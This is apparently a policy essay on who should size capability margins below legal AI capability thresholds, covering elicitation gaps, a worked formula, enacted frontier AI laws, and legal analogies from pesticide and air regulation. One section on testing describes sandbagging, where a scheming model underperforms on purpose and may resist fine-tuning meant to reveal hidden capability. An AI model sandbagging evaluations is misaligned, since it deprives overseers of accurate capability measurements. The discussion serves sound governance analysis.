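# Who should set the size of capability margins in AI law: legislatures, regulators, standards bodies or developers

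## What a capability margin is and which decisions it involves

A capability margin is how far below a legal capability threshold a duty starts to apply to an AI model. The threshold is the level of measured ability at which the duty is meant to apply. Both terms concern the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers test these models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A developer whose model reaches the threshold might have to limit who can use it, notify a regulator, or guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) against theft.

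A capability margin makes legal duties apply at a lower test score than they otherwise would. Lawmakers have reason to want one because a test can miss part of what a model can already do, and people can make the model more capable after the test. Nobody knows the exact size of either effect, and estimates go out of date as techniques improve, so someone has to choose the size of the margin and review it later. There are arguments for giving that job to legislatures, regulators, standards bodies or developers.

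### Why test scores run low

A capability threshold starts from a particular danger. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, imagine an official who must decide whether to allow a system that could help employees sabotage critical infrastructure. They place the threshold where the system can write code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They say a usable threshold is reasonably convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and leaves experts little to argue about in the results. They also advise testing at the critical level and "within a certain margin of it". Their margin is a range of test difficulty, but a legal margin depends on testing across such a range, because a test set only at the threshold can show that a model fell short but not whether it was by 5 points or 40.

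Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example through better prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what someone can get the same model to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a model would reach with about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would put in. Testers can easily fall short of that. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that models which fail without tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) often succeed once they have them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites this observation and concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

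More effort by testers narrows the gap but does not close it because, as the Google DeepMind researchers point out, there is always some further way to improve a model's performance on a task. Testers therefore have no natural stopping point. They could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the researchers think this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of safety effort.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, treats sandbagging as hypothetical. It proposes supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) as a safeguard, on the grounds that a scheming model could not get around such training without a sudden, large jump in capability. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are less confident.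 They argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that advanced systems may be able to resist fine-tuning, and that the training examples may be too poor or too narrow to bring the ability out. If they are right, gaps measured on past models are a weak guide to how much a sandbagging model can hide, and a modest margin would not cover the hidden capability.

The other source of error is post-deployment enhancement, which is an improvement that someone makes to a trained model after testing, such as a better tool, a new prompting method or fine-tuning. A developer may release a model widely and then learn, when someone discovers a new technique, that its safeguards were too weak for what the model can do. Developers cannot take back models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Raman and colleagues therefore advise staying well below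 human expert level for such models, for example at halfway to that level.

### The formula and a worked example

The simplest way to size a margin adds the two effects together:

trigger score = capability threshold − capability margin

capability margin = elicitation gap at test time + (expected gain per month × months until the next test)

The trigger score is the test result that sets off the duty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law sets its capability threshold at 70 on a 100-point test of some dangerous ability. Testers estimate that their elicitation understates a model's ability by 4 points. They expect new tools and techniques to add 1 point a month, and the next test is 6 months away. The margin is 4 + (1 × 6) = 10 points, so the duty applies to any model that scores 60 or more.

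| Test score | Estimated ability on the test day | Estimated ability at the retest | Duty with no margin | Duty with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 62 | 68 | No | No |
| 63 | 67 | 73 | No | Yes |
| 71 | 75 | 81 | Yes | Yes |

The margin changes the outcome only for the model that scored 63. Its estimated ability on the test day is 67, and at 1 point a month it reaches 70 after three months. Without a margin, the developer would have no duty during the three months then left before the retest, although people could by then get the model to perform above the threshold. The model that scored 71 is over the threshold on its measured score alone. The model that scored 58 avoids the duty by 2 points, so if the testers have underestimated the gap by more than that, it too will pass 70 before the retest.

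A margin also places duties on developers whose models never become dangerous. If the testers had elicited the full capability of the model that scored 63, and no enhancement followed, its developer would carry the duty although the model was 7 points short of the threshold. Gekker and colleagues warn that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict can restrict useful models needlessly and erode trust in testing. Raman and colleagues favour conservative thresholds but reject any so low that every detectable increase in capability counts as intolerable, partly because developers would then have a reason not to look for increases.

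Choices that look like technical details can change the margin. With a retest after 3 months instead of 6, the margin shrinks to 7 and the trigger score rises to 63, so whoever sets the testing schedule also sets part of the margin. The choice of statistical estimate matters as much. Raman and colleagues note that a developer can compare the threshold with either the average estimate of a model's effect or the upper end of the confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies. If the testers' best estimate of the gap is 4 points but the upper end of their range is 7, using the upper end with a 6-month retest gives a margin of 13 and a trigger score of 57, so the duty now applies to the model that scored 58.

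The formula works even less well for models with open weights. Retesting helps when a developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access, but after an open release the developer can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. The formula must therefore count all the months in which people will go on using the model. If 70 stood for human expert performance in the example, the halfway rule would put the trigger score at 35.

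Much of the literature includes the margin in the threshold instead of stating it separately. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds at "highly conservative levels", and *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats a sufficiently conservative threshold as a way to make up for imperfect elicitation. A law with a threshold of 60 applies to the same models as a law with a threshold of 70 and a margin of 10, but the second is easier to revise. If testers improve and the gap falls from 4 points to 2, an official working from 70 minus 10 can move the trigger score to 62. An official who has only the number 60 cannot tell how much it was lowered to allow for doubt about the test.

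### Five decisions that different bodies can hold

"Setting the margin" covers several separate choices.

1. Whether the law requires a margin. A legislature could let duties begin at the threshold and rely on better testing, or it could demand a margin and say nothing about its size.

2. The unit. Gekker and colleagues allow a threshold to take the form of a test score, a count of software vulnerabilities found from a given list, or "high-school level performance". A margin of 10 points has a meaning only in the first case. Raman and colleagues count in levels when they recommend drawing the line several levels before a model can replicate itself. A unit tied to one named test also lasts only as long as the test does, and models quickly surpass many benchmarks.

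3. The method for sizing the margin. This includes the formula, the choice between an average and a cautious estimate, the retest interval, and how hard testers must try before they report a score.

4. The number itself, which is 10 in the example. If the method is detailed enough, the number follows from the inputs, and real influence passes to whoever estimates the 4 points and the 1 point a month.

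5. Who checks. Someone has to judge whether the elicitation was serious and whether the inputs were honest. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that developers document the elicitation process and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review.

Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The question concerned only thresholds, so an expert could want an outside body to decide what counts as dangerous and still want the people who run the tests to estimate the elicitation gap.

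A legislature can write the size of the margin into a statute, where only another act can change it. A regulator can set it by rule under a standard in the statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports, for example, that New York has given rulemaking authority over frontier AI to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A standards body, or the drafters of a code of practice (a document that shows one accepted way to comply with a law), can publish the number and revise it on a schedule. Developers can set their own margins, subject to disclosure and outside checks, in their frontier AI frameworks, which are their published accounts of how they set thresholds, test models and handle severe risks.

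One law can also divide the work. A legislature might require a margin, a regulator prescribe the method, the developer calculate the margin, and an independent auditor check the calculation.

### What enacted laws contain

California and New York have both passed frontier AI laws that leave developers to define capability thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. The duties don't specify a test, score or margin. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same words. Both laws also require the developer to comply with its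 own framework, and New York backs this with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer could therefore be legally bound by a margin that it set in its own framework.

Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a mandatory audit by an independent third party. The EU's AI Act imposes four obligations on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the think tank CSIS, describes those obligations as broadly worded, with the detail left to a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for a margin but doesn't fix its size.

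None of these four laws appears to set a numeric capability margin, or even a numeric capability threshold from which to subtract one. For California and New York, this is clear from the wording of the duties. For Illinois and the EU, it rests on the law firm's and the think tank's descriptions. The CSIS comparison runs only to June 2026 and omits Asian laws such as South Korea's, so the finding is not worldwide.

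The prominent numbers in these laws measure harm, training computation and revenue rather than capability margins. The state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Their scope depends on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model is covered. California and New York set it at 10^26 operations. Illinois uses the same threshold and applies its law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds.

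Compute appeals to legislators for practical reasons, some of which SB 53 lists. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets both criteria fairly well. A capability score meets them less well, because no score exists until someone has trained and tested the model.

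A compute threshold does not depend on how well a model's abilities are elicited. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's SB 53 whether it scores 30 or 75 on a test of dangerous ability, and a better tool that adds 10 points to its score does not change that. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by counting the computation in any later fine-tuning by the developer. But it leaves out fine-tuning by anyone else, and prompts and tools add ability with almost no training computation.

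The EU's lower threshold is more cautious than the American one in that it covers more models, but it is not a capability margin, because nobody derived the tenfold difference from an estimate of what tests miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for third-party assessment of AI companies, uses training compute as its example of a regulatory proxy that went wrong, and warns that a metric that works today may work less well in a year. The same warning applies to a capability margin, because its size depends on the gap and the monthly gain, and both change.

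## The case for writing the number into statute

There appears to be no published proposal to write a capability margin, such as a fixed 10 points, into statute. The closest work is by lawyers who study how to define frontier models and explain what a statute can do that a regulation cannot. The closest working example is American pesticide law, into which Congress wrote a safety margin in 1996.

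### What a fixed number offers

If the number were in statute, developers would know in advance what the law required. Suppose the trigger score is 60, a developer's current model scores 50, and its engineers expect the next one to score about 12 points higher. They can start building the required security before they train it. Under a law that asked only for "an adequate margin", they would have to guess what a regulator or court would later accept, and might spend too much or too little on security.

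Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers a way to judge when this certainty is worth the cost of providing it. He calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator settles it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to do the research in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who acts under one has to work out what it requires. Lawmakers bear the cost of creating a rule once, but the savings recur each time someone applies it, so rules are the better choice when people will apply them often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

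Invented figures show how this applies to a capability margin. Suppose it costs $20 million to research and enact a margin of 10 points, and $1 million to enact the words "an adequate margin". Suppose also that the number saves $0.5 million in advice each time a developer tests a model. The savings would cover the extra $19 million after 38 tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) estimates that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. Ten firms each testing four models a year would reach 38 tests within the year. If Congress had to replace the number every six months at the same cost, the savings would never cover the extra cost.

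Kaplow's analysis supports setting the number in advance, but it does not show that a legislature should set it. An agency regulation that specified 10 points would also be a rule in his sense, and developers could plan around it for as long as it lasted. The case for a statute therefore depends more on uniformity, democratic authority and durability.

A statute would give every firm the same number. California and New York let developers define their own thresholds, so a model that scores 63 could trigger a duty for a firm with a 10-point margin but not for one with a 3-point margin. A common number would remove the advantage of choosing the narrower margin, but it would treat firms alike only if they tested equally well. Suppose two models both have a true ability of 65, but one developer's testers miss 2 points and the other's miss 8. The models score 63 and 57. If the trigger score is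 60, only the more careful developer has the duty, so a statute that fixed the margin but ignored elicitation would reward weak testing.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), by Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, observes that statutes are slow and politically difficult to pass but have more democratic legitimacy and legal resilience than regulations. Legitimacy matters for a capability margin because its size is partly a political choice. Testing cannot settle how much burden on harmless models is worth accepting for protection against dangerous ones. Legislators answer to voters for such choices more directly than agency officials do.

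A margin written into statute is more legally resilient than one set by regulation, because opponents can challenge a regulation on grounds that don't apply to a statute, such as that the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it. Bullock and colleagues describe a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor" in a federal energy law. The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower, and a manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won, but the association could hardly have sued if Congress had written "3 horsepower" in the act. Opponents could still challenge a statutory margin as unconstitutional, but that case is usually much harder to win.

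A margin set in statute would also be hard to narrow without anyone noticing. An agency can reinterpret its own guidance, and a developer can publish a new version of its framework, but a legislature has to pass a bill to change the number.

Bullock and colleagues still think that specific capability criteria may suit a regulation better than a statute, especially if someone will have to update them often, and that statutes would more typically describe capabilities in general terms. The closest a US legislature came to fixing a capability level was probably California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The version the state Senate passed that May covered models trained with 10^26 operations, as well as models trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test set a level of ability by reference to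 one year's models, with no score or margin, and legislators later dropped it.

### The tenfold factor for infants and children

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 governs how much pesticide residue the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows on food. Toxicologists typically start from the highest dose that caused no harm in animal tests. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The act adds another factor of 10 for infants and children. In one study of the weedkiller metolachlor, the highest harmless dose for dogs was 9.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.097 milligrams, and the extra factor would cut it to 0.0097.

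The factor works much like a capability margin because it covers what the tests may have missed. Congress intended it to allow for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data.

The factor of 10 originated in a 1993 National Academy of Sciences report on pesticides in children's diets. According to EPA, the committee recommended that regulators consider a factor of *up to* 10 for harm after birth and for incomplete data. Congress turned this into a flat 10 and let EPA use a different factor "only if, on the basis of reliable data," that factor will be safe for infants and children. Anyone who wants a smaller factor must therefore produce the evidence, and without it the factor stays at 10. In its 2002 guidance, EPA accepted a presumption in favour of 10 and left room for a larger factor.

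EPA has nevertheless departed from the factor of 10 in most cases. *Children and Pesticides* (2000), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the first official count. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (2020), by Naidenko of the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, gives the fullest recent count and collects those that others made in between.

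| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2000 | First 105 pesticides with a decision | Extra factor in 49 |
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphates, a group of insecticides that affect the nervous system | Full tenfold factor in 13 |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | Extra factor in 11, tenfold in 5 |
| GAO, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | Tenfold in 22% |
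| Naidenko, 2020 | Long-term dietary exposure to 41 pesticides other than organophosphates | Extra factor in 5, tenfold in 3 |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates assessed since 2015 | Tenfold in 11 |

Naidenko concludes, citing the 2000 GAO report, that EPA used the factor infrequently from the start, although 49 out of 105 is nearly half. The counts also measure different things, since some include factors of 3 and others only the full 10. A low rate does not show that EPA broke the rule, because the act allows a smaller factor when the data are good. In 2019, for example, EPA proposed lowering the factor for pyrethroid insecticides from 3 to 1 because, it said, new studies showed that children were no more sensitive to them than adults.

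The insecticide chlorpyrifos is better evidence that an agency can get around a statutory default. EPA applied the tenfold factor in 2016 and removed it in 2017. According to Naidenko, EPA justified the change in one paragraph that relied on a manufacturer's unpublished study, which had not been peer reviewed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered EPA to revoke the legal limits for chlorpyrifos or make them safe, and EPA revoked them. Another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, overturned the revocation in 2023.

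An earlier case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2011), concerned the factor itself. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had asked EPA to withdraw the limits for dichlorvos, another insecticide, and objected when EPA refused. The Second Circuit struck down part of EPA's order because the agency had not explained why it left out the tenfold factor in assessments that relied on a study of human subjects. But the court rejected NRDC's argument that EPA had to finish a separate screening programme for hormone disruption before it could lower the factor. In 2012, EPA's *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand* gave a longer explanation and reached the same result.

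A court could thus make the regulator give reasons, but the number did not guarantee a wider margin. A statutory capability margin with the same kind of exception would probably work similarly. Developers or the regulator would have to show with reliable data that the elicitation gap was smaller than the default, and judges could check that they had tried to show this. The protection would depend on how strictly judges interpreted "reliable".

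A fixed number can also be circumvented by changing the measurement it applies to, as EPA's assessments of metolachlor show. EPA applied a children's factor of 1 in both 2018 and 2019, but in 2019 it proposed to base the exposure limit on an older rat study, in which the highest harmless dose was 26 milligrams instead of 9.7. That would raise the limit 2.7 times with no change to any safety factor. A developer or agency could get around a 10-point capability margin in the same way, by switching to a harder test on which every model scores lower.

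### The Delaney Clause and better measurement

Congress had already written a number with no exceptions into law. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbade regulators to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, so the permitted amount was in effect zero. The clause also applied to some pesticide residues, mainly those that became more concentrated during food processing.

The practical effect of a zero limit depends on how small an amount chemists can detect. If they can detect a substance only above 1 part per million, a food that contains 50 parts per billion of it will pass. Once they can detect 1 part per billion, the same food fails, although the statute has not changed. Chemical detection improved enormously after 1958, and animal testing identified more carcinogens, so the clause came to forbid traces that the 1958 Congress could not have known about.

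EPA tried to solve the problem in 1988 by allowing residues whose cancer risk was negligible. The Ninth Circuit held in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the clause did not permit this, however small the risk. Congress then passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the clause's fixed zero and set a single health standard for residues in food. EPA summarises that standard as "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The same act created the tenfold factor, with its exception for reliable data.

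The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

A fixed capability margin would have a similar problem. Suppose a model's true ability is 62 and will reach 68 by the next test, still below the capability threshold of 70. If testers miss 4 points, it scores 58, below the trigger score of 60. If better methods cut the gap to 2 points, it scores 60 and the duty applies, even though the model is no more dangerous and no legislator has voted to extend the law. The right margin would then be 8 rather than 10.

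A fixed margin can also become too narrow. If new tools and techniques start to add 2 points a month instead of 1, the margin should be 4 + (2 × 6) = 16 points. A fixed margin of 10 would then miss models that score between 54 and 59, even though they could reach 70 before the retest. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, only ever became stricter as detection improved.

### Obsolete numbers and the entity-based alternative

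Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this objection in a 2026 essay on the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill. The bill would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. King praises it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute because, he argues, criteria that fit today's models will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable".

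An obsolete test is a more serious problem for a capability margin than a badly chosen number. If 10 points is too many, a legislature can change it to 8. But if every new model scores close to 100 on the named test, no number of points will separate the dangerous models from the rest, and the legislature has to choose a new test and a new number. US export controls on supercomputers ran into both problems. Officials had to keep revising the limit on computing speed, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

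Compute thresholds already show how outdated a statutory number can become. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that when the Biden administration first used the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. She cites projections by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She thinks the figure has no strong technical basis. Because the three state laws share it, developers who operate in all three states have only one threshold to track, but any error in the number affects all three laws.

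Supporters of a statutory number can reply that legislatures amend laws, and King himself accepts that later legislation could overwrite the parts of the FRONTIER Act that depend on model size or training cost. New York made similar changes before its law took effect. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed a $100 million compute-cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. New York can evidently change a technical definition quickly, but it did so to match California's wording, not in response to new measurements. By contrast, Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticides from the Delaney Clause, and did so only after a court had blocked the agency's own solution.

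Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these numbers by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need far fewer updates, because frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and because legislators without technical training can follow spending more easily than capabilities.

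Like Raman and colleagues, they worry that triggers based on dangerous capabilities discourage developers from looking for them. The example of the two models with a true ability of 65 supports this worry, since the developer that tested less thoroughly escaped the duty. A spending trigger removes that incentive, because the developer falls under the law regardless of its test results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their approach. The first is that a company might split its spending among several legal entities to stay under $1 billion. They think courts already have tools against this in corporate, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They worry more about the second objection, that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller developers, and concede they have no very good answer for how to regulate models behind the frontier.

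A number written into statute can miss its target. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest oversight for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid that oversight because it had no revenue yet.

A company's spending also doesn't show which of its models need protection. A law might require every developer that spends more than $1 billion to publish its safety plans and report incidents, without testing any model's capabilities. But if the law also required developers to restrict access to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, somebody would have to decide how close to that capability a test result must be to trigger the restriction. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating companies doesn't make capabilities easier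 to detect and measure. A legislature that adopted their trigger would still have to set a capability margin for such duties, or choose someone else to set it.

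## The case for agency rules under a statutory standard

A legislature can write the purpose of a capability margin into law and leave its size to an agency. The statute might require safeguards to begin early enough to leave an adequate margin for what tests miss. An agency with technical staff and access to the models would then propose a figure, such as 10 points, take comments from developers, scientists and the public, and publish a final rule with its reasons. US lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment rulemaking. When the evidence changed, the agency would repeat it to revise the figure, without a new statute.

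Developers would still know the margin before they trained a model, which is the certainty Kaplow values in a rule. An agency could also fit the margin to the quality of each developer's testing. Under a single margin of 10, only the more careful of the two developers whose models had a true ability of 65 had the duty. Suppose the agency instead adds 6 points of expected gain to each developer's elicitation gap, which was 2 points for one and 8 for the other. The margins become 8 and 14, and the trigger scores become 62 and 56. The models score 63 and 57, so both developers have the duty, as they should, because both models could reach 71 by the retest. A statute could contain the same formula, but someone would still have to examine each developer's testing to estimate its elicitation gap.

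In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and four co-authors recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, rather than specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Besides the trade-off between cost and certainty that Kaplow describes, they note that rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its purpose. They also recommend that regulators closely supervise how developers follow the principles, and that policymakers urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

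For a capability margin, this sequence might start by requiring each developer to account for whatever testing misses and to report how it did so. The agency could use those reports to prescribe a method, and later a number or a range. This advice is based on the assumptions that frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Those assumptions describe elicitation well. But without close supervision, developers would in effect choose their own margins during the first stage.

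### The Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety"

American air pollution law has divided the work in this way since 1970. Section 109 of the Clean Air Act tells EPA to set national limits on common outdoor pollutants at the level its Administrator judges necessary to protect public health, "allowing an adequate margin of safety". The Act does not give a number or formula for the margin. Congress intended it to cover both uncertainty about known hazards and hazards that research had not yet identified.

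EPA's 1978 limit for lead in air shows how an agency turns such a phrase into a number. EPA judged that 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was the highest safe level for an individual child. Blood levels vary among children who live in similar conditions, so EPA calculated that the average had to be 15 for 99.5% of children to stay below 30. It attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to food, water and other sources, which left 3 for air. It estimated that each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air added about 2 to a child's blood level. The limit was therefore 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

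The lead industry sued, arguing among other things that EPA had piled one cautious assumption on another. In *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limit and held that Congress had let the Administrator decide how to provide a margin. The Supreme Court later upheld Congress's delegation to EPA in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

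Because EPA had published each step, critics could see which estimate to attack. They could challenge a capability margin in the same way if it were built from an elicitation gap, a monthly gain and a retest interval.

### How late the reviews have run

In 1977 Congress required EPA to complete a thorough review of every limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, with advice from an independent scientific committee. EPA has usually missed the deadline by years. For each of the six pollutants that now have limits, the table gives EPA's first completed review after 2000 and the decision before it.

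| Pollutant | Previous decision | First completed review after 2000 | Years between | Source of the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978 | 2008 | 30 | Court order |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994 | 2011 | 17 | Court order |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1996 | 2010 | 14 | Court-approved settlement |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996 | 2010 | 14 | Court-approved settlement |
| Ozone | 1997 | 2008 | 11 | Court-approved settlement |
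| Particulate matter | 1997 | 2006 | 9 | Court-approved settlement |

In all six cases, health or environmental groups had sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens take EPA to court for missing a mandatory deadline. In an earlier case, *American Lung Association v. Browner* (1994), a federal court in Arizona ordered EPA to finish a review of particulate matter, which it had last completed in 1987.

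When EPA finally revised the lead limit in 2008, it cut it from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre because research had found harm at much lower blood lead levels. EPA had left the old limit in place for thirty years, even though it had a duty to review it for most of that time.

Courts have also sent back limits that EPA failed to justify. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent back the 2006 annual limit for fine particles because EPA had not adequately explained how 15 micrograms per cubic metre protected health, including children's, with an adequate margin. EPA's scientific advisers had recommended 13 or 14. In 2012 EPA lowered the limit to 12. Such orders can take a long time to have an effect, though. The same court asked EPA in 1998 to explain why it had set no short-term sulphur dioxide limit to protect people with asthma, and EPA did not answer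 until 2010, when it set one.

More recent reviews have come closer to the timetable. EPA completed an ozone review in December 2020, about five years after the previous decision, and tightened the fine-particle limit in February 2024, a little over three years after deciding to keep it unchanged.

The record supports giving a regulator a deadline that outsiders can enforce, but not a five-year cycle for capability margins. The monthly capability gain from new tools and techniques could double between two releases of the same model family, which could leave the margin too narrow for years.

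### Could the FRONTIER Act reach capability margins?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a US House bill, comes closest to giving a US agency the job of setting capability margins. King praised it for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation under the act.

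The requirements would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to publish a framework and comply with it, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If the Under Secretary required frameworks to include a capability margin, developers could therefore be penalized for not complying with it.

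Neither the rulemaking section nor the framework section mentions a capability margin, so any authority for the Under Secretary to require one has to be inferred from their wording. Section 3(b) requires the regulations to address, "at a minimum", each framework element listed in section 4(a). These include how a developer identifies its risk thresholds and how it assesses whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. A regulation about assessing capability could plausibly cover what to do about capability that the assessment misses.

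Other wording suggests a smaller power. Section 4(a) concerns information about how the developer does these things, and the thresholds are those the developer uses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

On this reading, a regulation that required developers to state their margin and explain its size would be the easiest to defend. One that prescribed the method, for instance by requiring developers to count both the elicitation gap and the gains expected before the next test, would be defensible but open to challenge. One that fixed the margin at 10 points would be the hardest to defend. It would also be hard to apply, because developers choose their own tests and thresholds under the bill, and 10 points on one developer's test may represent a much larger difference in capability than 10 points on another's. The Under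 Secretary would have to impose a common test first.

The bill's aim is also less clear than the Clean Air Act's. Its central standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", means mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill applies this standard to the outside verifiers who would assess the largest developers, but section 3(b) contains no standard for the minimum requirements. If an official used the verifiers' standard to set a capability margin, a model's benefits would count in favour of a narrower margin, whereas EPA sets air limits on health grounds alone.

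The SAFE AI Act, a rival proposal that exists only as a discussion draft, would give an agency broader power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, two other bills from the same week, and describes FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. An agency with those powers could probably set a capability margin as part of a safety standard. However, most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

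The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had not become law as of 4 December. In September its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since begun to rewrite the bill and, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, may go ahead without him.

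Trahan's new outline, published on 19 November, would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If states can set stricter rules, a federal capability margin would be a minimum, and developers might face a wider one in California or New York.

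Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump will still be able to veto legislation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

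### The European Commission's unused power

The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission revise a trigger without a new law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for models that pose systemic risk, including the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

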